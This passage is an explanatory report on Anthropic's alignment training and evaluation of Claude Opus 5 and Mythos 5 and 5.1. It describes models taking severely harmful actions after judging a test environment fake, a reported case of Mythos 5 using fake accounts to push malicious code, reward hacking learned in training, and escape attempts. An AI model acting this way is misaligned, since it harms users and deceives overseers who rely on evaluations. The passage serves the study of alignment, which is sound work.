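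Simulated tests also make the improvement hard to interpret. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly saying that the environment was fake. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it is in a simulation.

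Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. It hypothesizes that updated training environments explain the decline, and one experiment supports this. The company's *alignment environments* teach a model to respect limits. In one kind, developers take an ordinary task, make it impossible for a legitimate reason, and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

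While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with a few early environments of this kind and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks it was a mistake to remove the environments.

The supporting experiment starts from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, where the average score for biased reasoning was 5.2. Ordinary training lowered the score to 4.1 in the released model, while training from the same checkpoint with more alignment environments lowered it to 2.8.

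This is stronger evidence than the trend across models, because both versions share the same first half of training. Anthropic also wasn't tracking biased reasoning during training, so the improvement didn't come from training on the test. But with one run per version, some of the difference could be due to chance. The released version also had other changes to its rewards, including a penalty for needless clarifying questions.

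Anthropic describes the extra environments as "more diverse", but they also add a reward for stopping when a task is impossible. The model might have improved just as much if these tasks had all been alike. To isolate the effect of variety, Anthropic would have to train two versions of the model with the same number of impossible tasks and the same reward for stopping, one with only coding tasks and the other with many kinds of work.

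The experiment can't explain the whole improvement in later models either. Anthropic also removed many environments that rewarded cheating, and it suspects that cheating learned in training is the main reason some models attempt to escape more often than others. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were trained with both changes.
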